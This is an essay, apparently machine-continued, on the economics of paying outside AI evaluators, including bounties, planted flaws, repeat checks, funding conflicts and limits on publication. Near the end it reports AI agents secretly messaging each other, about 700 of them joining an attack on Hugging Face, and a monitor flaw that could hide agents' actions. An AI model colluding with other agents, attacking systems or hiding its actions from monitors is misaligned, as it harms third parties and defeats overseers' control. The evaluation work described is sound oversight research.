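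Suppose an hour of work on the measurable task is worth v₁ to the employer, an hour on the other task is worth v₂, and each extra hour on the first takes k hours away from the second. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the best commission for an hour's worth of results on the first task is

v₁ − kv₂

The employer should pay for what it gains minus what it loses elsewhere. If the two tasks don't compete for time, k is zero and the worker should receive the full value. If every hour spent on one task is taken from the other and both are equally valuable at the margin, the best commission is zero. If the loss exceeds the gain, the best commission is negative. If the worker dislikes risk, a noisy measure brings the commission closer to zero.

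Holmstrom and Milgrom go further when the unmeasured task is vital, meaning the whole job is worthless without it. The best contract is then a fixed wage with no incentives. Their example is a builder whose punctuality the owner can check but whose care and attention to detail the owner can't. The result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work willingly and need rewards only to go beyond it. That assumption is reasonable for a nonprofit whose staff took the job because they worry about AI, but less so for a consulting firm that bids for evaluation work alongside its other business.

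Suppose the nonprofit has 80 days to look for two flaws. One is a jailbreak that would do $1 million of harm and takes an average of ten days to find (λ = 0.1). The other is the original $10 million flaw, with λ = 0.02. At α = 0.5 and with no incentive pay, the nonprofit would spend about eight days on the jailbreak and 72 on the serious flaw, and would avoid $4.1 million of harm on average. If someone offered $500,000 for the jailbreak alone, because they can verify only that flaw, the nonprofit would spend about 28 days on the jailbreak and 52 on the serious flaw. It would almost always find the jailbreak, but its chance of finding the serious flaw would fall from 0.77 to 0.65. The average harm avoided would drop to $3.7 million, and the payer would spend about $470,000.

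A clawback has the same bias, because it penalises an evaluator only for misses that come to light. If missed jailbreaks come to light 90% of the time and missed hidden tendencies 5% of the time, an evaluator with a $1 million fee at stake faces an expected loss of $900,000 for missing a jailbreak and $50,000 for missing a hidden tendency.

The best remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom is to split the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a steady wage. For AI evaluation, that would mean paying outside hackers per jailbreak and paying a separate team a salary to study deception or to review the developer's risk argument. The split fails if the salaried team can also collect the bounties in its spare time. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers who can't measure performance often restrict outside work for this reason.

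Evidence from other industries gives the theory some support. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on American electronics firms, some of which employed their own salespeople while others used independent agents on commission. The best predictor of a firm's choice was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales, and firms that found it hard tended to employ their own. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on AI evaluators.

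### Planting a flaw

Another way to deal with hidden effort is to plant a flaw in the system for the evaluator to find. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, propose this for bug bounty programmes, which invite outsiders to look for weaknesses in an organisation's software. A prize for a bug that may not exist is worth less to a searcher than its face value, and planting a bug removes the doubt about whether there is one to find.

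In the model, each searcher knows what searching would cost them and decides whether to take part. Each participant has some chance of finding each bug, and if several find the same one, a random draw decides who gets the prize. The organisation has a limited budget and can spend part of it on prizes for planted bugs whose difficulty it chooses.

The main result is that one planted bug is enough. A planted bug serves only to attract searchers, so the organisation does best to put all the money for planted bugs on the one that is easiest to find. Planting helps if the organisation cares a lot about finding real bugs, if real bugs are likely, or if its budget is small. In one numerical example, there are two potential searchers and at most one real bug. The bug exists with probability one half, and if it does, each searcher has an even chance of finding it. Finding it is worth 2 to the organisation,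 and the budget is 0.5. Without a planted bug, the organisation gains 0.088 on average. If it spends three-sevenths of the budget on a planted bug that anyone who looks will find, it gains 0.111 on average, about 26% more.

Planting a flaw helps when real flaws are rare. If the flaw in the worked example has only a 10% chance of existing, the evaluator would not search for it for a $500,000 bounty. If the developer also planted a flaw that was equally hard to find and offered the $500,000 for that one, the evaluator would search for 80 days. Since it couldn't tell which flaw was which, it would have to report both. On average, the search would cost $161,000 and avoid $400,000 of harm.

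But the planted flaw has to be hard to find, because an evaluator that found an easy one early could collect the prize and stop searching. In the model of Gersbach and colleagues, an easy flaw is best because searchers choose only whether to search, not how long.

Planted flaws can also measure effort without a prize. Gersbach and colleagues suggest using them as milestones that show how far searchers have probed a system. If a developer hides ten flaws as difficult as the real one, an evaluator that works for 80 days should find about eight. This would expose an evaluator that had barely looked, but the measure is rough. An evaluator that stopped after 46 days would still find eight or more about 17% of the time.

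There has to be proof of which flaws were planted. Otherwise a developer could dismiss an embarrassing discovery as one of its own plants, or claim afterwards to have planted a flaw that never existed. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the organisation publish a cryptographic commitment before the search begins. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment hides its contents until the organisation opens it, and the organisation can't change them in the meantime. A notary could do the same on paper. Gersbach and colleagues also consider zero-knowledge proofs, which could convince searchers at the start that a planted bug exists without hinting at where it is, but these are harder to build for practical software.

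Planting a flaw is easier in ordinary software than in an AI model. A programmer can insert a faulty line and remove it later. To plant a tendency to sabotage, a developer would have to train a copy of the model to misbehave in rare situations, and the evaluator would then spend some of its few days on a model that nobody intends to release. The extra training might also change the copy's behaviour in other ways. People can only plant flaws they have thought of, so an evaluator can score well on planted flaws and still miss an unfamiliar kind of failure.

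### Sending a second team

The payer can also have somebody else repeat part of the work. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, independent back-checks of pollution readings helped keep environmental auditors honest. A repeat test can catch a lazy evaluator directly, and it also makes a clawback more powerful by raising s.

Suppose that accidents and users would reveal a missed flaw only 10% of the time, so that a clawback would have to be $5 million to get the evaluator to work for 80 days. If a second team repeats one evaluation in four, also for 80 days, the chance that a missed flaw is discovered rises to 28%, and the necessary clawback falls to about $1.8 million. The repeat tests add an average of $40,000 to the cost of each evaluation. The first evaluator must not know in advance which evaluations the payer will repeat.

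The second team's effort is also hidden, but easier to motivate. The team can receive a bounty for each flaw the first team missed, and it has no reputation to protect by agreeing with the first team. Its expected bounty shrinks as the first team improves, for the reason Bova and his co-authors give, though the payer can slow this decline by planting a few flaws.

A second team that runs the same tests as the first gives little protection, because it will miss any flaw the first team's methods can't detect, and a model that recognises one team's tests may recognise the other's. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), outside assessments can confirm a developer's evaluations and add independence of method, but these two aims can conflict. Repeating the same test shows whether the first team did its job. Using a different test is more likely to find something new, but a discrepancy might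 then mean that the second team had a better method, not that it worked harder.

Outside assessors currently check mostly the developer's tests and rarely each other's. One obstacle is access, since a second team would need the same model version, the same settings and enough time before the release. Another is that evaluators don't always write down what they did in enough detail. Canada's industry department, ISED, advises them in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to disclose enough for others to judge the quality and limits of an evaluation and, where feasible, to repeat it.

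### Writing down the hours

If the payer could observe the evaluator's working days, it could pay for them directly and wouldn't need prizes. At α = 0.5, the 196 days that are best for society would cost about $391,000. Getting the same effort from the money-minded evaluator with a bounty would take $5 million, and the evaluator would nearly always collect it. Reliable records of time and resources could therefore save a lot of money, even though they can't show how well anyone used the time.

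AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard on working conditions, deals with this partly by setting expectations for time. It notes that an evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, but this is calendar time, and effort also depends on how many people are working. In the example, one specialist working for 20 business days has a 33% chance of finding the flaw, while four specialists have an 80% chance. Readers of a report that gives only the evaluation's dates cannot tell these cases apart.

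A second standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers the reports that developers publish with their models. McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff of METR and SecureBio, consulted 23 experts from governments, companies and civil society. They want developers to make clear what their tests of chemical and biological dangers measure, how they ran the tests and how the results affected their decisions. An outside reader can then check whether a report contains enough detail to be worth relying on. This helps in judging whether a test was a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities, but the standard covers only one area of risk.

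*Audit Cards* (2025), by Staufer, Yang and colleagues, comes closest to a standard for reporting an evaluator's effort. It proposes a checklist that covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had (including computing power, time and funding), how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 published evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 against the checklist, giving each item 0 if the report left it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The scores measure only how much the reports disclosed, so a report could score well for stating that nobody had reviewed it.

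| Item | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the auditors tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Review of the work | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection, pay and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The items that would help a reader judge effort scored near the bottom. Seven of the 20 reports gave some information about access or resources, but none gave a thorough account. Only three included anything about how the auditors were chosen or paid, or about conflicts of interest. All three came from developers, and their disclosures were mostly about the people hired as a human comparison for the model. None of the seven reports from METR, Apollo or government institutes scored anything on this item.

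Outside evaluators have since become more open, as SecureBio and METR were about their work for OpenAI in 2026. But these are individual choices, and few rules require such openness. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, guidelines and company policies and found that only two, neither of them a company policy, called for reports to cover access and resources.

They also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations or related policy. Several said that the time available directly affects quality and that they would welcome agreed timeframes, but one pointed out that time is hard to measure when the work is chaotic. A tester may wait two days for a broken connection to be fixed, run a script overnight and have the decisive idea outside work. The survey acknowledges that thorough reporting takes time from evaluators who are already short of it. At $2,000 a day, a week of extra paperwork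 costs $10,000, which would otherwise pay for about five days of searching.

A bigger weakness is that outsiders can't check the figures. An evaluator with a reason to hide a lazy search also has a reason to inflate its hours, and one that charges by the day has a reason to work slowly. The developer can check more easily, because the tests usually run on its own systems, where it can count the requests. This resembles the market that Bova and his co-authors describe, in which companies know how good their auditors are and the government doesn't. A developer could publish the counts with the evaluator's consent, but it has little reason to draw attention to a light search that found nothing.

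## Who pays the evaluator

Even under the same contract terms, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can hire somebody else next time, while a foundation has no particular reason to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might wonder after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

In the worked example, this worry is an expected loss, L, which the evaluator suffers if it reports a serious flaw:

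B = b + mαH + r − L

Suppose future work for the developer is worth $1 million to the nonprofit after costs, and reporting the flaw raises the chance of losing that work by 20 percentage points, so L is $200,000. At α = 0.5, the evaluator searches for 55 days, compared with 80 if reporting didn't put future work at risk, and its chance of finding the flaw falls from 0.80 to 0.67. At α = 0.25, it does the contract minimum instead of 46 days. At α = 0.1, the harm avoided by reporting is worth only $100,000 to the evaluator, so it would do better not to report the flaw even if it happened to find it. Fear of losing a client therefore does the most damage when the client already ignores most findings.

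### Money from developers

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and some decline. It promises that no payment depends on an assessment's results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report and, read strictly, bounties and clawbacks too, which leaves flat fees and fees for time. But the promise covers only the current assessment. OpenAI still decides whom to invite for the next model, so L remains.

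The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published make the agreement's terms confidential. An evaluator that signed such a contract would apparently need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee. This may be one reason evaluators' reports contain so little about pay.

Anthropic made a much larger commitment in September 2026, when it agreed to pay Accenture to embed evaluators at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Some of that will presumably go to tools and training. If Anthropic spent $1 billion entirely on testers at $2,000 a day, it would get 100,000 days of work a year. That is the work of about 400 people, while METR has fewer than 50 staff.

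Anthropic conceded that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. It was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that it was odd for a company to announce an arrangement and say in the same post that it would prefer a different one.

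On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports the letter's minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, and the evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the companies. Accenture has other business with Anthropic, as the two companies market services built on Claude to banks, drug researchers and public agencies.

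Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's evaluation fees, which should make it more willing to write a harsh report than a start-up with one client. But such a report might damage its other business with Anthropic and put off the customers to whom it sells Claude. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Anthropic considers Accenture's commercial experience an advantage because Accenture knows how companies use AI. Both the conflict of interest and the experience may matter, but nobody outside the two companies can tell how much.

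### Money from donors and governments

METR has not accepted money from AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. According to CNBC, METR took no payment from OpenAI when two METR employees and a contractor helped write a report on the Hugging Face break-in.

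But METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for evaluations, research and engineering. In an earlier fundraising post, METR listed this among its conflicting incentives and said that several developers provided free access even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. If a developer cut off the tokens, METR could use donations to buy access to public models at the normal price, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model from anyone else. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can therefore still have a large L.

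The same post describes another conflict. At the time, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now accepts no donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies.

METR doesn't take developers' money, but it still competes with them for staff. To follow arguments that depend on how a company trained its model, it needs people who could otherwise work for that company, and it has to pay them accordingly. Staff who move between evaluators and developers also bring conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees of developers often can't sell their shares for some time, and that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have assessed.

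Critics of METR, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responds that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, The Straits Times reports. This addresses direct payments but not looser ties, which are harder to measure and difficult to avoid when an evaluator hires from a small pool of specialists.

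Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support a large field. When Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, invited proposals on evaluating AI capabilities, it expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million lasting six months to two years. At $2,000 a day, the largest would pay for 2,500 days of work. An evaluator on a grant of that length soon has to ask for another, and there are few donors to ask. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources funded much of the outside work in its sample, and that developers themselves sometimes paid.

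Donors can also prefer certain findings. Those who give because they worry about AI may be more willing to renew a grant after an alarming report than after a reassuring one. If an alarming report raised the chance of renewal of the $1 million in future work by 20 percentage points, L would be minus $200,000, and the nonprofit would search for 97 days instead of 80. That is closer to the amount of searching that is best for society, but the nonprofit would also have a reason to exaggerate what it found.

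Evaluators funded by government may face political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have reduced the independence of American federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. A government courting investment from AI companies might prefer evaluators that say little in public, and a new government might want them to speak out.

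### When bond issuers started paying

Nobody has compared AI evaluators before and after a change in who pays them. Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, did go through such a change. They once charged investors for the grades. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years, Moody's was paid by the companies it graded while S&P was still paid by investors, and both graded many of the same bonds.

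Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's grades for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers instead of investors, its grades were lower than Moody's for the same bond. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's didn't change its source of income during those years, and a general improvement in companies' finances would have raised its grades too, so such an improvement can't explain why S&P's grades rose relative to Moody's.

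S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. That cut the interest rate on a typical bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees, where it had more to gain, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more at stake. If S&P had adopted a more generous scale, its other ratings should have risen as well.

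*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reaches a different conclusion about the same period. It found that once issuers were paying them, agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies that investors paid. Their more optimistic grades were also associated with higher future profits for the issuers. The paper suggests that a contract brings the agency closer to the issuer and so gives it more private information. If so, S&P's higher grades could have been more accurate.

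The two studies could both be right, because an agency can learn more about its clients and still inflate some of their ratings. Private information may also matter most for weaker borrowers, which would explain part of the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found, though it is less clear why it should matter more where fees are higher.

The argument from information is weaker for AI, because an evaluator doesn't have to take a developer's money to see its secrets. Anthropic answered more than two dozen private questions from METR without paying METR. The pressure from clients may well be stronger, because only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, whereas a rating agency that lost one issuer still had hundreds of others.

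*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates 40 monthly rounds of a market in which six developers compete for customers, partly on published test scores. In one version, the evaluator became a company that charged developers for extra attempts at its tests and gave paying developers an early look at new ones. Compared with the market without these sales, the market became more concentrated in 30 runs where the actors followed fixed rules, but less concentrated in two runs where language models made most of the decisions. Dave and colleagues regard neither effect as established.

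In both runs with language models, the gap between test scores and what customers got widened slightly. This fits the idea that a developer that can buy more attempts will publish its luckiest score. However, the simulation is about public leaderboards and provides little evidence about evaluators looking for dangerous flaws.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that a different payer can improve auditors' work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court required plants that could pollute heavily to file a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and take readings. The average plant reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the work cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Evidently many auditors weren't taking all the readings they reported.

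In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it. They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool they had raised for the study. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings during unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks.

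In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, ranking them by how far their readings differed from the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500. This kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of the other plants, without telling the auditors in advance, to check how accurate the old system was. The table compares the two systems. The first two rows give the share of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, the range where an auditor might put an invented number.

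| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% of readings | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, while the back-checks showed 59% of readings above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

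In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at their other plants. The difference therefore wasn't simply due to better auditors choosing to work under the new system. It is also unlikely that auditors became more honest just because they earned more, since the extra income would have helped them do proper work at all their plants.

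Plants also polluted less under the new system. Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at plants in both groups about six months after the last audit visits. The average reduction was 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary from plant to plant, and most of it was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, but Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings were real.

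The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

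Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment, back-checks and the higher fee each contributed to the improvement. Accuracy pay started a year later, which provides some evidence of its effect. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as it began. But the researchers didn't randomise that timing, so another change at the start of the second year might explain the jump.

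They also doubt that the parts would work alone. Auditors paid a higher fee without back-checks could keep the extra money. With back-checks but no random assignment, they would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again. If they were assigned at random but paid too little, they could not afford to take the readings.

The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. In 2015, the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the regulator also adopted a fee set in advance.

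The problem in Gujarat resembles hidden effort in AI evaluation, but pollution is much easier to check. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney ten days apart, while two teams looking for a hidden tendency to sabotage might honestly disagree. Random assignment also makes less sense for AI evaluators, because SecureBio and Apollo Research can't do each other's work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

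The larger difference is that in Gujarat a truthful report went to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, while an AI evaluator's report goes first to the developer. Changing who pays could therefore make evaluators more candid without making developers any more responsive.

### Pooling the money

Two proposals would apply something like Gujarat's central payment to AI. Koivula and Tlaie want the leading developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute about $10 million to $50 million. They say this is in the range of what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

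At $2,000 a day, $10 million would pay for 5,000 days of work, or about 25 searches of the length that is best for society at α = 0.5. But the formula is based on capital spending, which understates the scale of what OpenAI and Anthropic build because they rent much of their computing power. A charge on total computing spending would treat them more like Google, which owns its data centres.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the first money. Assessors would have to meet eligibility rules and rotate after a set period with one company. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

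The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would act as a neutral intermediary and assign auditors to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support formally accredited auditors, and the government would directly oversee the auditing firms.

Pooling developers' money reduces L because no single developer can then end an evaluator's income. Suppose six developers share control of a fund equally, so an offended one has a sixth of its former power to cut the evaluator off. L falls from $200,000 to about $33,000, and the nonprofit searches for 77 days instead of 55. This assumes the other five don't mind the harsh report. Pooling won't protect the evaluator if all six would rather not fund a strict one.

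Another argument for pooling follows from Arrow's point that information costs almost nothing to copy. A developer with θ = 0.1 values a finding at $125,000 and would pay for 11 days of testing. If the same weakness affects three such developers, the finding is worth $375,000 to them together, and a fund acting for all three would pay for 66 days, though each developer would still prefer the other two to pay.

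That temptation is the main weakness of any voluntary scheme. Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from the German inspection associations known as TÜV, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. A boiler explosion wrecks the owner's own premises, so in the terms of the worked example θ was high, and owners had good reason to pay for inspections. But the AI harms that worry evaluators most would fall largely on people other than the developer.

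The Federation's scheme is also opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out. Even a legal duty might not make every developer take part. In Gujarat, plants risked closure if they failed to file an audit, but about 30% of plants in the study filed none in a given year. Some of those plants claimed the rule didn't apply to them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the developer still controls |
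|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paid assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI | The next contract, access, what to fix |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | The next contract, access, what to fix |
| METR | Donors and governments | METR and the developer, by agreement | Access, free tokens, what to fix |
| Common fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Developers, by size of investment | The fund | Whether to join, what to fix, probably access |
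| Clearinghouse (Federation of American Scientists) | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Whether to join, what to fix, probably access |

The clearinghouse could also favour evaluators who suit the administration if federal agencies have become more open to partisan influence, as the Federation argues. Random assignment among qualified auditors would limit this, but only if the accreditation rules were fair.

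The Gujarat experiment gives these schemes less support than it might seem to, because it tested central payment and random assignment together with back-checks and, later, pay for accuracy. The Federation's four main recommendations include neither back-checks nor pay for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie mention the four-eyes principle, under which a second person checks the work, but not surprise re-tests or accuracy pay. If a fund guaranteed an evaluator's income and nobody checked its work, the evaluator could do very little and lose nothing.

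Both schemes would also have to secure time with the models. If a developer allows only 20 days of work before release, the nonprofit would use all 20 no matter who paid it, because it would want to work 55 days even with L at $200,000. Money from a fund might make its report more candid, but wouldn't lengthen the search.

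## What evaluators may publish

A candid report does less good if only the developer may read it. Publication can also change how hard the evaluator works. It earns the evaluator a reputation, r in the reward formula, and the prospect of publication can raise α by making the developer more likely to fix what the evaluator finds.

### Reputation and pressure

Suppose publishing the serious flaw in the worked example is worth $200,000 to the nonprofit, because it makes grants and staff easier to get. At α = 0.5, the reward for finding the flaw rises from $500,000 to $700,000, and the nonprofit searches for 97 days instead of 80. If the developer can block the report, and would do so half the time, r is worth only $100,000 on average and the search lasts 90 days. Because the evaluator has to decide how long to search before it knows what the developer will allow, the possibility of a veto reduces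 its effort even when the developer ends up approving the report.

Bad publicity about an unfixed flaw affects the developer much as the extra legal damages considered earlier do. If the publicity would cost the developer $1 million, α again rises from 0.5 to 0.75 at θ = 0.2. Together with the reputation, this raises the evaluator's effort from 80 to 113 days and the average harm avoided from $4.0 million to $6.7 million. Most of the gain comes from the developer's response, since the average would have reached $6.0 million even if the evaluator's effort had stayed at 80 days.

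That response depends on how much worse a developer looks when a report describes an unfixed flaw than when it describes a fixed one. If the report cost the developer $1 million in both cases, α would stay at 0.5. If a report about a fixed flaw cost it $400,000, the difference would be $600,000 and α would be 0.65. An evaluator that wants fixes should therefore give the developer time to make them and credit it for them in the report. METR did something like this with Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research. It published both versions of its review and promised another if Anthropic's public revisions materially changed METR's opinions. Readers could see which objections depended on corrections that Anthropic had yet to publish.

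When the developer decides which evaluators to invite, the $1 million publicity cost would also reduce the amount of testing it buys, as the legal damages would. A developer that expects evaluators to publish may fix more of what they find but invite fewer of them.

### Misuse, trade secrets and lost access

Publishing a flaw can help people exploit it. In the example, the threat of publication avoids an extra $2.5 million of harm per finding, because the developer fixes another quarter of the flaws. The developer still refuses to fix the last quarter, and those flaws become public. The threat reduces total harm as long as publication adds less than $10 million to the $10 million of harm that each of these flaws already causes.

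A working method for getting weapons advice from a chatbot could easily fail that test. A finding that a model tends to sabotage its user's work would be much less useful to a criminal. An evaluator can also report that a flaw exists without explaining how to exploit it, which keeps most of the pressure on the developer while avoiding most of the danger. Testing creates some risk even if nobody publishes anything, and SecureBio reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate.

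Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety findings. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, The Indian Express reported in October 2026. Others familiar with the talks said the companies feared evaluators' staff might take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

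Evaluators take their own precautions with sensitive information. METR (2026) sorts it into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. This must make the work harder, since they can't ask most of their colleagues for advice.

An evaluator that publishes something unwelcome may also lose access. In the example, an expected loss of $200,000 from this would cancel the $200,000 gain in reputation, and the nonprofit would go back to searching for 80 days, as it would if it published nothing.

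### OpenAI's contracts and the Frontier Risk Report

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers could use their work for research and publication if the use was non-commercial, revealed no confidential information without permission, and had OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and anything testers discovered by using them. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and named reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after such a review. But the excerpts did not limit the grounds on which OpenAI could refuse approval.

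A model stopped being "non-public" when OpenAI released it to the general public. An evaluator could therefore expect more freedom after an ordinary product launched, but a model that OpenAI used only internally might never become public. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets.

METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*. It first wrote a private report for each of the four companies, which then approved the non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It did not ask them to approve the draft, but it made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

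METR called the lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement, but said that the pilot did not provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst safeguards had left after seeing its private report, the public would have read about the other four without learning that a fifth had taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the terms would have hidden it. Companies that stayed also had some power, because METR knew they could leave.

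The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also said it had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions because it needed good relationships with companies.

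In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. METR gave this as an example of how its relationships had affected the report, which suggests that it did not hold flattering claims to the same standard. It also avoided inviting prominent comparisons between the companies. Developers probably fear comparisons most, since a customer who learns that one company monitors its AI agents badly needs to know whether the others do better before switching. By leaving comparisons out, METR gave up much of the pressure that publication could have put on α. In return, four competitors showed it their internal models, which it might not have seen otherwise.

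### Two investigations at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research carried out two projects at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In the first, from July 21 to August 11, each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The researchers had deep access to internal code and documents, and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions.

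OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If OpenAI did patch them, the threat of publicity can't have been the main reason, because the public would never have seen the details. A developer has a strong interest in monitoring its own agents, so θ was probably high for these flaws. A private report can be enough in such cases, though outsiders have to trust the developer's account of the result.

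The second project was the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 AI agents had been exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

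OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.

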